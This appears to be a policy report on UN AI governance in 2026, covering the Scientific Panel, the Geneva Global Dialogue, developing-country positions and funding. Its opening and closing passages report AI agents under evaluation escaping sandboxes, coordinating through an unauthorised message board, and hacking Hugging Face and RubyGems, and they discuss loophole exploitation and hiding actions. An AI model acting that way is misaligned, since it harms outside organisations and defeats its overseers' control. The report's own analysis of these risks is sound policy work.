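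Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The Panel considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet that capable agents with such goals could escape human control. It explains how training can reward a system for exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, and how greater capability can help it find more loopholes and hide what it did. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

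In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio said that three conditions had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure can spread across borders. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but did not recommend any of them.

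The brief shows that the Panel can give an early warning even though governments removed that explicit task from the 2025 resolution. The brief took about two months, far less than the annual reporting cycle. The Panel could produce it because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed a good deal and METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated. If a developer kept a similar incident secret, the Panel would have no power to demand the facts.

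Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel's brief wrongly concentrates on the model's alignment, which draws attention away from those who built and deployed it. In their view, a company gave agents a fixed goal in a poorly secured environment, and the agents did what their training made likely. They also object to language that implies human motives, such as the statement that agents "willingly" made a sacrifice for their group. The critics would rely on corporate liability, which does not require agreement about the chance of catastrophe.

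The criticism is partly fair. The Panel discusses liability but dwells on its difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. But the Panel does not absolve the company. The press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training and deployment. One incident can involve both poor security and bad training goals, and fixing the security would not fix the goals. The emphasis on liability has another weakness for a risk-bearing state, because a judgment against a foreign developer is worth little if no court with power over the company will enforce it.

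### Whether seats change what a panel writes

The IPCC offers the longest record of developing countries' participation in a global scientific body. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that about 45 per cent of countries, all outside the group of industrialised states, had never had an author. When the IPCC chose 721 experts for its sixth assessment in 2018, 44 per cent came from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 37 per cent for the fifth. The AI Panel started at a similar level, with 17 members from the G77 excluding China, or 19 including it, although the two definitions of a developing country differ.

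*Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced the careers of the experts who assessed ways to limit climate change. American and British institutions had trained a large share of them, including many from developing countries. The study concluded that broader geographic participation may do less to diversify viewpoints than people had assumed. The same may be true of the AI Panel, given the careers of several of its members.

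An older dispute suggests that having authors on a report may matter less than having the power to approve it. In the IPCC's second assessment, economists reported estimates that put a much lower monetary value on a death in a poor country than on one in a rich country. Two of the chapter's seven authors were Indian, but the objection came from developing-country governments, which in 1995 changed how the summary for policymakers presented the estimates. The chapter kept them. The AI Panel has no government approval stage because the 2025 negotiators refused the G77's request for a plenary. The United States and China therefore cannot dilute a finding, but a developing country also cannot contest one before publication.

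The *International AI Safety Report* provides a closer comparison. The states that attended the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and Bengio also chairs it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, while the experts kept full discretion over the content. More than 100 experts contributed, and the report credits many writers from British, American and European institutions, such as Oxford, Berkeley and the Alan Turing Institute.

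The two reports agree closely on frontier risk, and the UN Panel cites the safety report for several of its main points, including developers' control over safety testing. They differ more in scope. The safety report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, and the UN Panel's report adds farming, health care, languages, children's rights and the distribution of economic gains. The Panel's broader membership could explain this difference, but so could its mandate to assess opportunities and impacts as well as risks, which governments set before the Panel had any members.

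The report cites several panel members' own research, including Bengio's safety report, a paper on African languages that Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates co-wrote, and work by Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany on why models produce fluent falsehoods. Members evidently bring in the literature they know, so a seat can affect which studies governments hear about. But the figures on the world's neglected languages come from a study that Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote, so an expert from a rich country can also bring a developing-country concern into the report.

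The Panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies are skewed towards large firms and formal jobs. Adding African or Latin American members would not fill these gaps, because members can cite only existing research and cannot commission new studies. But those members could press for a thematic brief on, for example, which languages no developer has tested for safety. Governments can also ask for one, since the Panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

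## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report to governments on 6 July 2026, the opening morning of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. For most developing countries, the two-day meeting in Geneva was their first chance to speak in an international forum created to discuss AI governance. They mainly asked for access to AI and the means to use it. Few asked for international rules, and no G77 member that made a national statement in the government plenary asked for a limit specifically on frontier models.

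### Preparation under El Salvador and Estonia

The co-chairs were Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN in New York, and Rein Tammsaar, her Estonian counterpart. They consulted governments in January and April and held sessions on the proposed themes in May. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said they also received 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN's transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

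The co-chairs grouped the seven topics in resolution 79/325 into four clusters: AI's social and economic implications, gaps in capacity and access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that governments and other participants could apply to lead the discussions. Ministers from Gabon, Senegal, Costa Rica and Spain served as the government discussion leaders, so G77 members held three of the four government posts.

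In January the G77 asked for a strong role for governments, an inclusive format and location, and attention to financing, capacity-building and technology transfer. Its April list was more detailed. It supported the four clusters but named subjects they neglected, and it made several requests about the timetable. On 8 May it set out its position on the first two clusters.

| G77 request | Month | What the Geneva meeting provided | Result |
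|---|---|---|---|
| A strong focus on governments | January | A government plenary, with other participants in most sessions | Partly met |
| Financing, including the Global Fund | January, April | No separate session; speakers raised it | Partly met |
| Environmental effects of AI | April | Discussion in the first cluster, but no mention in its title | Partly met |
| Effects on jobs | April | Discussion in the first cluster | Met |
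| Uses in farming, education and health | April | Discussion in the first cluster | Met |
| Effects of unilateral coercive measures | April | No session | Not met |
| Accountability of technology companies | April | Part of the discussion on safety | Partly met |
| No overlapping sessions | April | Two clusters at the same time | Not met |
| A longer, undivided government plenary | April | Two sessions on different days, with speakers left over | Not met |
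| More interaction with the Panel | April | A one-hour presentation without questions from governments | Mostly not met |
| A summary at the end | April | Reports from all four clusters on the second afternoon | Met |
| Interpretation | April | Six languages in the plenary | Met |
| Access to compute, data and models | May | A main subject of the second cluster | Met as a topic |
| A voice in setting standards | May | Discussion only, as the Dialogue sets no standards | Not met |

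In April the G77 thanked the co-chairs for trying to avoid simultaneous sessions and asked them to continue, because many of its delegations are small. But the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows the first two clusters, which the group had addressed in its long May statement, running at the same time on the afternoon of 6 July. The overlap mattered most to small delegations, since a country with one delegate had to choose between the discussion of jobs and languages and the one about computing power.

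The G77 had asked for sessions not to run in parallel, but they did. One argument for parallel sessions was that they allowed more people to speak. The cluster on capacity alone had 43 speakers.

The G77 did better on substance, although resolution 79/325 had already guaranteed many of its subjects a place in the discussion. The environment was a better test because the resolution doesn't list it. According to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, an official of the UN Environment Programme opened the first cluster by pointing out that its title omitted the environment. One of the cluster's co-chairs then added it to the discussion. The G77 could therefore get a subject discussed, but it had little success with requests that required more time or a different timetable.

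### Who attended and who spoke

Accounts of attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. At the closing session, Tammsaar gave more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, repeats his figures. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. The higher figures probably count registrations, while the lower ones count actual attendance. If all 163 delegations represented UN members, 30 member states were absent.

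Getting to speak was harder, because the programme allotted the government plenary three and a half hours, far too little for 163 delegations. Most national statements were limited to three minutes, and those by heads of state and blocs to five. The plenary heard 56 speakers, including those for the G77, the European Union and other groups. The co-chairs closed it with an apology to those still waiting, who could send written statements for the website.

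The organisers switched off each microphone at the time limit. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, was cut off during the last of its four priorities, before reaching the passage in its written text on how to judge the Dialogue's success. The Republic of the Congo's foreign minister and the American representative also ran out of time mid-sentence. No Caribbean or Pacific island state spoke in the government plenary.

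Linda Bonyo, a lawyer who co-chaired the human rights cluster, named two people who could not attend because they were refused visas. She said the average African participant had spent €2,500 to attend, while some others had paid €200. The G77 had asked in January for a location that would make it easier to participate, and in April for travel support.

### What developing countries asked for

In July the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Its four priorities were permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. It supported safety, transparency and human oversight, but added that countries need concrete help to put these principles into practice. It proposed measuring the Dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing,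 technology and partnerships.

In May, the G77 had taken a firmer position on risk, saying that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". Its July text includes neither a similar statement nor its April call to discuss the accountability of technology companies. The G77 did not explain the omissions. A five-minute speech can cover only a few subjects, and capacity-building is the one on which the group's members and China most easily agree.

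Several of the least developed countries described basic obstacles to using AI. Malawi's minister listed unreliable electricity, expensive data and devices, and low digital literacy. He said his country had to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". Uganda noted that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. Mali wanted AI development to include the least developed countries and African languages.

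The Maldives spoke of the many small island states in its position and asked the countries at the frontier of AI to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall". Costa Rica said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had received 1 per cent of global investment in AI. Guatemala asked for AI systems that recognise indigenous languages and knowledge. Chile proposed an international network of sandboxes, controlled settings where countries could test AI under common rules.

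Kenya expressed the position of a risk-bearing state most clearly, warning that countries in the global South could remain consumers of technology "while bearing risks and harms they did not create". The remedies it proposed were affordable compute, open data, safe and accessible models, skills, financing and a part in setting standards, but it did not ask for restrictions on the developers who create those risks.

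The transcripts allow a rough count of how common this choice was. The sample is the 35 national statements that G77 members other than China made in the government plenary, excluding speeches on behalf of groups. A statement counts under access and capacity if the speaker asked for technology, money, skills, data or infrastructure, or for collective action to close gaps in them. It counts under rules or bans if the speaker sought a new international agreement on AI or a ban on some use of it. General support for fairness, safety or ethics counts under neither.

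| UN regional group | Statements | Access and capacity | International rules or bans | Limits specific to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 13 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 28 | 5 | 0 |

All ten least developed countries in the sample asked for access or capacity. The five requests for rules or bans came from Algeria, Bahrain, Eswatini, Iraq and Mali. Algeria sought a global agreement, and Mali wanted international rules that protect developing countries' rights, including over data. Bahrain is leading exploratory work for a study of a possible AI treaty. Iraq wanted to keep AI out of lethal weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's civilian mandate.

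Eswatini came closest to making a demand about frontier AI. Its prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and called for enforceable, auditable rules, according to *Setting the Scene*, a United Nations transcript of the first day. He added that AI systems should not be allowed to determine their own growth outside human authority. That limit would cover a highly autonomous frontier model, although he proposed no test or threshold for one.

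Another reader might classify a few of the statements differently, because speakers ran out of time and the transcripts are machine-generated. Lebanon, for example, wanted safeguards and warned of "AI models gone wild" but named no specific rule. Cambodia asked governments to share information about emerging AI capabilities and monitor incidents together, which would improve safety without limiting what developers may do. Requests for access would still be far more common if such cases were reclassified.

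The setting also influenced the result, because the plenary's theme, "harnessing the benefits of AI for all", encouraged countries to ask for a share of those benefits, while safety had its own cluster. Costa Rica's minister, reporting from that cluster, mentioned shared evaluation methods, incident reporting and clear responsibilities for developers. Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, asked for shared safety-testing data. It also said that developers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, which was the most direct demand on developers in any joint statement by developing countries at the plenary.

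Capacity and safety can also support each other. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told the closing panel that bridging the AI divide and governing AI's risks were a single agenda, because the countries left out are exposed to those risks too. A government does need people who understand the technology to enforce a safety rule, although training regulators in Malawi would not give them authority over a company in California.

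Organisations from the global South went further than the G77. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also called AI a development issue first and foremost and supported the Global Fund. But the South Centre wanted mandatory technology transfer and asked for developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

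Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that two Southern networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement asking for tougher limits on AI. They called for a precautionary approach, a binding treaty on human rights violations by companies, and a global moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as social scoring and spyware. They also wanted a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries. They did not ask for a pause in the development of more capable general-purpose models.

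### The American and Chinese positions

The United States took part, although it had stayed away from the Dialogue's launch and voted against the Panel's membership. Its representative, Katie Strickland, said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. She wanted to spread the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, among partner countries, and had not mentioned the UN when her microphone went off.

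China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who described the UN as the primary channel for global AI governance. He said all countries had an equal right to develop and benefit from AI, and offered capacity-building projects and open-source models. He also advocated ethics reviews and a balance between development and safety. In the session on AI divides, Ambassador Jia Guide described digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The remark was probably aimed at the United States.

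The two governments disagreed about the UN's role, but both promised technology to developing countries and neither proposed an international limit on its own developers. Agreement on wider access is weak evidence that developing countries influenced either government, because both already want foreign customers for their companies. Developing countries may still be able to bargain over price and terms. Thailand, for example, presented itself as common ground between competing powers and offered to serve as a test site for AI governance.

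The clearest calls for binding rules came from rich countries without a leading AI developer. Austria wanted a binding framework for the use of AI, and Luxembourg's prime minister was willing to support binding international rules where voluntary principles fell short. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks. The G77, the largest bloc present, endorsed none of these proposals in its July statement.

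### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs published their summary in September 2026. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds promise for sustainable development but also has wide-ranging implications, so countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
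- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governments, companies and other institutions have to work together to govern AI, and the UN gives them a distinctive place to do so.

The first two areas follow the G77's argument closely. The group had said in July that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape AI, and the co-chairs likewise put capacity above access alone. The bloc probably influenced this wording. But the co-chairs did not need governments' approval for their summary, and the two areas call for nothing from host states beyond what they had already offered in some form.

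The G77 contributed less to the area on human rights. EJIL: Talk! notes that the G77 statement does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and concludes that a rights-based approach divides jurisdictions. The division looks smaller in the national plenary speeches, where Botswana, India, Indonesia, Mozambique and Qatar endorsed human rights. A joint G77 position also has to suit China, so its omissions are poor evidence of what most members think.

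Frontier AI, testing before release and incident reporting are not mentioned in any of the four areas, although speakers in the safety cluster had discussed evaluation and incidents. The co-chairs also recorded disagreement over the scope of AI governance and its institutional form. On scope, for example, Guterres and Iraq raised AI weapons in their speeches despite the civilian mandate, and the UN Environment Programme wanted the environment named on the next agenda. On institutions, Austria wanted a binding framework, which was incompatible with the voluntary cooperation that the United States preferred. The Netherlands favoured separate national frameworks that could work together.

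Indonesia's position was "capacity before compliance", which is understandable for a government whose agencies and start-ups would have to obey any new rules. Malawi's minister complained that countries without the necessary scale were expected to meet the same high standards as others. An international rule that applied only to developers of the most capable models would avoid most of this problem, since few developing countries have any such developers. But no G77 member in the plenary sample distinguished between those developers and everyone else.

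### Whether a meeting without decisions is enough

The most common expectation before the meeting was that it would lead to tangible outcomes, which Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported as the aim of the process. Resolution 79/325 gave the Dialogue no decision-making power, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum". Governments left Geneva without a negotiated text or a new fund.

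Companies announced no new limits in the plenary sessions either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI had raced ahead over the previous year and governance had not kept pace, but he announced no restrictions on his company's models. Guterres called for a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any AI system accessible to children and accept independent oversight. He also urged companies to disclose their environmental footprint. Both proposals depend on companies agreeing to take part.

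The practical results were modest. The organisers opened an online hub for partnerships, and UN agencies presented an expanded directory of their AI projects. UNESCO's assistant director-general counted 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body. That figure supports the G77's request for better coordination, but the directory does not provide the computing power or money that developing countries had asked for.

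The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports another complaint from civil society. It describes a session that the group, which works on human rights and technology, co-hosted immediately after the Dialogue. Participants credited multilateral AI governance with creating places to exchange views, but said there was too little transparency about how contributions affect outcomes and that inclusion was still more symbolic than real. For example, a government or group that sent one of the 1,500 written submissions has no easy way to learn what it changed.

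Supporters can reply that a universal forum must agree on the problem before it can agree on what to do. Tammsaar opened the meeting by saying that its aim was to understand differences and find areas of agreement. Ryder expected governments to set the parameters for discussing governance before reaching full agreement. EJIL: Talk! partly supports this view, arguing that an inclusive UN process normally needs a minimum shared understanding of the problem. It finds one in universal access to AI and the ability to govern it, a theme it thinks could lead to commitments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also judged that the UN forum was advancing.

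The reply is convincing on access. Most developing countries described the same gaps, and the co-chairs recorded them. The next step would be to settle who will provide what. A second meeting that only described the gaps again would be hard to defend.

The Dialogue was much less convincing on frontier risk. On the first morning, Bengio repeated the Panel's warning that nobody can guarantee AI will follow instructions. Governments had the evidence, but the areas of convergence did not include this problem. EJIL: Talk! found that the national statements contained very little about a forum to stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

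Waiting also has a disadvantage. Tallinn observed that AI was changing every quarter and would soon change every month, while governance worked on a yearly cycle. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027, when its co-chairs must seek common understandings on priority areas. A government that wants frontier models among those priorities will first have to persuade other developing countries, most of which used their three minutes in Geneva to ask for other things.

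## Who pays for developing countries to take part

Every member state may attend the Global Dialogue and question the Scientific Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly, but it has to find the staff and travel money to do so. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly told the secretariat to work within existing resources and left travel support to donors. Donors have given little so far, and the much larger fund that Guterres proposed for AI capacity-building does not yet exist.

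### Small delegations

The Global Dialogue's FAQ gives the number of national delegations in Geneva but not their sizes. The G77 told the co-chairs in April that many of its delegations were small, but it gave no figures. The evidence on what small delegations miss is therefore indirect. More than 50 G77 members probably missed the February vote on the Panel's membership, although their New York missions did not have to travel for it.

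Attendance at a related event suggests that developing countries are widely under-represented. Slides from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, show that 21 per cent of participants at its 2025 AI for Good summit came from developing countries, whereas the G77, a coalition of developing countries, makes up 69 per cent of UN members. The summit also attracts companies and researchers, so the gap among government delegates may have been smaller.

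Delegations can remain small even when donors help. In another UN negotiation, the INC Secretariat uses voluntary contributions to pay for at most two delegates per developing country. Two people can cover two simultaneous sessions, but that leaves nobody free to consult allies or redraft a proposal. Small delegations mattered less in Geneva, where governments negotiated no text, than they will in 2027, when governments discuss the wording of common understandings.

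Many governments also have no one who could brief their delegates. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). A government without a strategy is unlikely to employ someone who can judge a frontier developer's safety tests.

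### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres issued that UN report, document A/79/966, in response to the Compact's request for financing options. The Advisory Body had recommended a global fund in 2024 because it found that no existing fund had the scale and mandate to give every country a minimum of AI capacity. It thought existing UN funds had limited expertise in AI, struggled to raise money from companies and did not always pay governments directly.

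Guterres proposed a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. It would concentrate on countries with the least AI capacity, where private investors see too little return. Over two to four years, a group of these countries would acquire basic computing power, data, skills, adaptable models and a national strategy. He argued that these basics would also let them take a meaningful part in talks on AI governance.

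If the money were divided equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing, each state would get between $11 million and $33 million. That could pay for training officials and for shared computing, but not for building a frontier model. The plan also focuses on using and adapting AI rather than on testing models built abroad.

The report describes several ways to raise or spend the money.

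| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction contributions | Technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions | Companies can decline |
| Digital asset contributions | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a small amount per transaction | Exchanges can decline |
| AI development bonds | Investors provide cash early and donor governments repay them over many years | Donors must make long-term pledges |
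| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt and the debtor invests an equivalent amount in AI | Creditors must agree |
| Co-financing | Development banks add loans to the fund's grants | Recipients take on debt |
| Performance-based grants | The fund pays as countries reach agreed targets | Countries with few officials may struggle to document results |

The transaction contribution is the most ambitious option. To raise $1 billion, companies would have to apply the highest suggested rate to $2 trillion of transactions, or the lowest to $10 trillion. Guterres cites the precedent of an airline ticket charge, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. At that pace, roughly $130 million a year, the AI fund would need more than seven years to reach its lower target. Unlike passengers paying the ticket charge, companies could also opt out of the transaction contribution.

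Vaccine bonds are a stronger precedent for raising money quickly. They nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years. But they worked because governments had made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and no government has to make such a pledge for AI.

A steering committee of donors, recipients' representatives, UN bodies and other stakeholders would guide the fund. Independent specialists would assess proposals, and contributions and decisions would be public. The report does not specify how many seats recipients would have, so donors could outvote them on every decision. Alongside the fund, one mechanism would coordinate other funders and another would match countries with donated computing time, training or data.

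According to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), Guterres set the target at $3 billion at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and described it as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, of which there are several.

There is no public record of a pledge or payment to the fund. The UN's tracker for the Compact lists the submission of Guterres's report as the completed milestone under *Objective 5.9*. In July 2026, the G77 was still asking governments to implement the financing options, and the South Centre was still calling the fund "proposed". Guterres pressed for the fund again in Geneva, where he also announced a network for exchange and cooperation on capacity-building, which is cheaper than a fund.

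A larger promise came from a 2025 summit on AI in Africa, which resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. Guterres warned in his report that several such announcements had no clear source of money, and that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing.

### Money for the Panel and the Dialogue

The UN has been short of cash because some governments pay their compulsory contributions late or not in full. An office that takes on new work without extra funding must take staff time from other work. The Dialogue relies on staff from ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital office (ODET) and Guterres's office, and ODET also hosts the Panel's secretariat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that shrinking donations encourage UN bodies to compete over mandates, and adds that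 member states did not want ODET alone to support the Panel.

The Panel has named four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The Panel did not disclose the amounts, any conditions or how much of the support was in kind (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). Resolution 79/325 requires donors' contributions to be public, and a list of names barely meets that requirement.

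The Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN trust fund launched in 2023, also raises money for the Panel, the Dialogue and travel. By the end of 2025 it had received $8.58 million, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026).

| Donors | Total, 2023–2025 | Received in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, Global Impact, Omidyar Network | $3,925,000 | $1,150,000 |
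| Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Finland, Italy, Czech Republic | $3,397,000 | $270,000 |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Singapore | $1,258,000 | $0 |
| Total | $8,580,000 | $1,420,000 |

Neither the United States nor China is on the list, nor is any frontier developer. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025) records contributions of $5.47 million in 2024. Contributions fell by 74 per cent in 2025. The general decline in aid explains little of this, since deposits in all the funds the office administers fell by only 8.5 per cent, according to its *2025 MPTFO Highlights* (2026).

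The Digital Cooperation Fund had $3.09 million left at the end of 2025, but it also pays for work on digital public infrastructure, open-source software and cities. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), sets fundraising goals of $4 million, $1.5 million and $2 million for projects in those areas, but none for the Panel or the Dialogue. The report still put total commitments at $8.6 million in March 2026 and did not list Japan or Spain, so their support for the Panel must have come later or through another channel.

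Voluntary funding can leave an established scientific body short of money. The IPCC (2026) reports that it has frozen a vacant post and cut staff travel. An IPCC official warned that only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived and that this threatened the current assessment, according to PINA, a Pacific news organisation. The AI Panel has far fewer members and no government plenary to pay for, but its donor base is also narrow.

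### Travel support for Geneva

The ASEAN Foundation, the German political foundations Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, and Slovakia's foreign ministry contributed to travel support for the first Dialogue. The FAQ lists these four contributors but not how much they gave or how many people they helped, and no public total exists for either. It is also unclear how many of the recipients were government delegates.

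One sponsor, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, published its terms. Its *Global Majority AI Fellowship* covered flights, airport transfers and up to three nights in Geneva, but only for civil society experts. By comparison, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) offers sponsored delegates to its talks on digital security a flight, accommodation and a daily allowance.

The Digital Cooperation Fund could have financed a broader scheme. Its *Terms of Reference* (2025) include a funding window for this kind of support, called "Inclusive Participation", but the annual report did not list it among the four active windows. In April, three months before the Dialogue, the G77 was still asking what progress the organisers had made on travel.

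Some groups took part from a distance. Globethics' *Civil Society Takes Its Seat at the AI Governance Table* describes a consultation with 15 organisations from Latin America and the Caribbean that could not travel to Geneva. In *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes*, Mosquera (2026) asks for permanent channels of this kind and for funding for poorer organisations between meetings. She runs a research group in Ecuador and spoke at the Dialogue herself. Written contributions cost little, but a government that relies on one cannot respond when another delegation objects to its proposal.

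### A year's cost for one least developed country

Suppose a least developed country in Africa wants to follow both bodies properly for a year. It has a mission in New York and sends two officials from its capital to the Dialogue. The travel cost is based on Linda Bonyo's figure of €2,500 for the average African participant in Geneva. The staff costs are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
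|---|---|---|
| Diplomat in New York | 30 of 220 working days; the post costs €110,000 a year | €15,000 |
| Technical official in the capital | Half-time; the post costs €24,000 a year | €12,000 |
| Travel to the Dialogue | Two people at €2,500 each | €5,000 |
| Total | | €32,000 |

The diplomat's 30 days include the Dialogue, preparatory consultations, Assembly briefings, G77 coordination and reports to the capital. Travel accounts for about 16 per cent of the total cost. If staff cost half as much, travel would still account for only 27 per cent. A free flight helps, but it does not cover the staff time needed to read the Panel's report and draft a position beforehand.

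The country would need more money to check a model itself. Hiring two engineers at €30,000 each and buying €40,000 of computing time would raise the total to €132,000. Even then, the team could test only what the developer made available, but it could find out whether a model's safeguards work in local languages.

Helping many countries to attend would be fairly cheap. Sending two people from each of the 92 vulnerable states would cost €460,000, less than a fifth of the Digital Cooperation Fund's balance at the end of 2025. Paying the full €32,000 for each state would cost about €2.9 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund. Travel money is therefore short more because of donors' priorities than because of the amount needed.

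### Whether donors buy silence

A government that depends on a company's donated computing power has a reason not to criticise that company. Officials know the company could decline to renew the donation, even if it never threatens to. Similar dependence could follow from a suggestion in Guterres's report that companies could offer poorer countries cheap or at-cost services and gain new customers and recruits in return. A health ministry that had built its systems on those services would find it expensive to leave.

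Host states could gain similar leverage by paying for delegates or equipment. There is no public evidence that a donor has changed what a developing country said in the Dialogue, and no host state or frontier developer is among the known donors to the Panel, the trust fund or travel support. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund financed by technology wealth support a body that warns about concentrated power, but they say their concerns about the Panel's funding are not evidence of capture.

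The usual reply is that disclosure and pooled funds reduce the risk, and the Digital Cooperation Fund's rules support this. Donors may direct money to a broad theme but not to a particular project or UN organisation, and companies must pass vetting. Three UN bodies, ODET, the UN University and the UN Development Programme, decide how the money is spent, while donors can only advise. A company that gave to this fund therefore could not choose which delegate travelled or withdraw a delegate's ticket after a critical speech.

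Pooling does less to limit donors' influence when there are few donors. Three donors provided all the money that the trust fund received in 2025, and two of them, both foundations, gave 81 per cent of it. The fund's managers would have reason to avoid offending either foundation, whatever the rules on earmarking. Developing countries have no seats on the committee that allocates the money. Disclosure lets outsiders see that a recipient depends on a donor, but it does not give the recipient another source of money.

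Tucker and colleagues recommend ring-fenced or pooled money for the Panel, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and separation between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat in ODET. Funding the Panel from compulsory UN contributions would remove the need to please individual donors. But the United States is the largest contributor to the regular budget, and it opposes the Panel and could pay late.

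Richer G77 members could more simply pay for travel through the Digital Cooperation Fund, which would let poorer members attend without owing anything to a frontier developer or its government. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all G77 members, have already given the fund $1.26 million, more than twice the estimated cost of sending two people from each of the 92 vulnerable states to one Dialogue.

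## Frontier AI risk and rival forums in the second half of 2026

When the first Global Dialogue ended on 7 July 2026, its co-chairs did not count frontier AI among the areas where governments were converging. Eleven weeks later, the Security Council met to discuss whether people could lose control of it. France, a permanent member of the Council, called the meeting, which followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. There is little sign that developing countries brought about the change. Meanwhile, China, the United States and France were gathering partners in smaller forums outside the UN.

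### Agents that left their test environments

The July break-in at the American platform Hugging Face, which the Scientific Panel examined in its September brief, began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. The company was testing its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep software away from outside systems. The agents got out, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face. In its reconstruction of the break-in, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

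OpenAI soon confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during similar tests.

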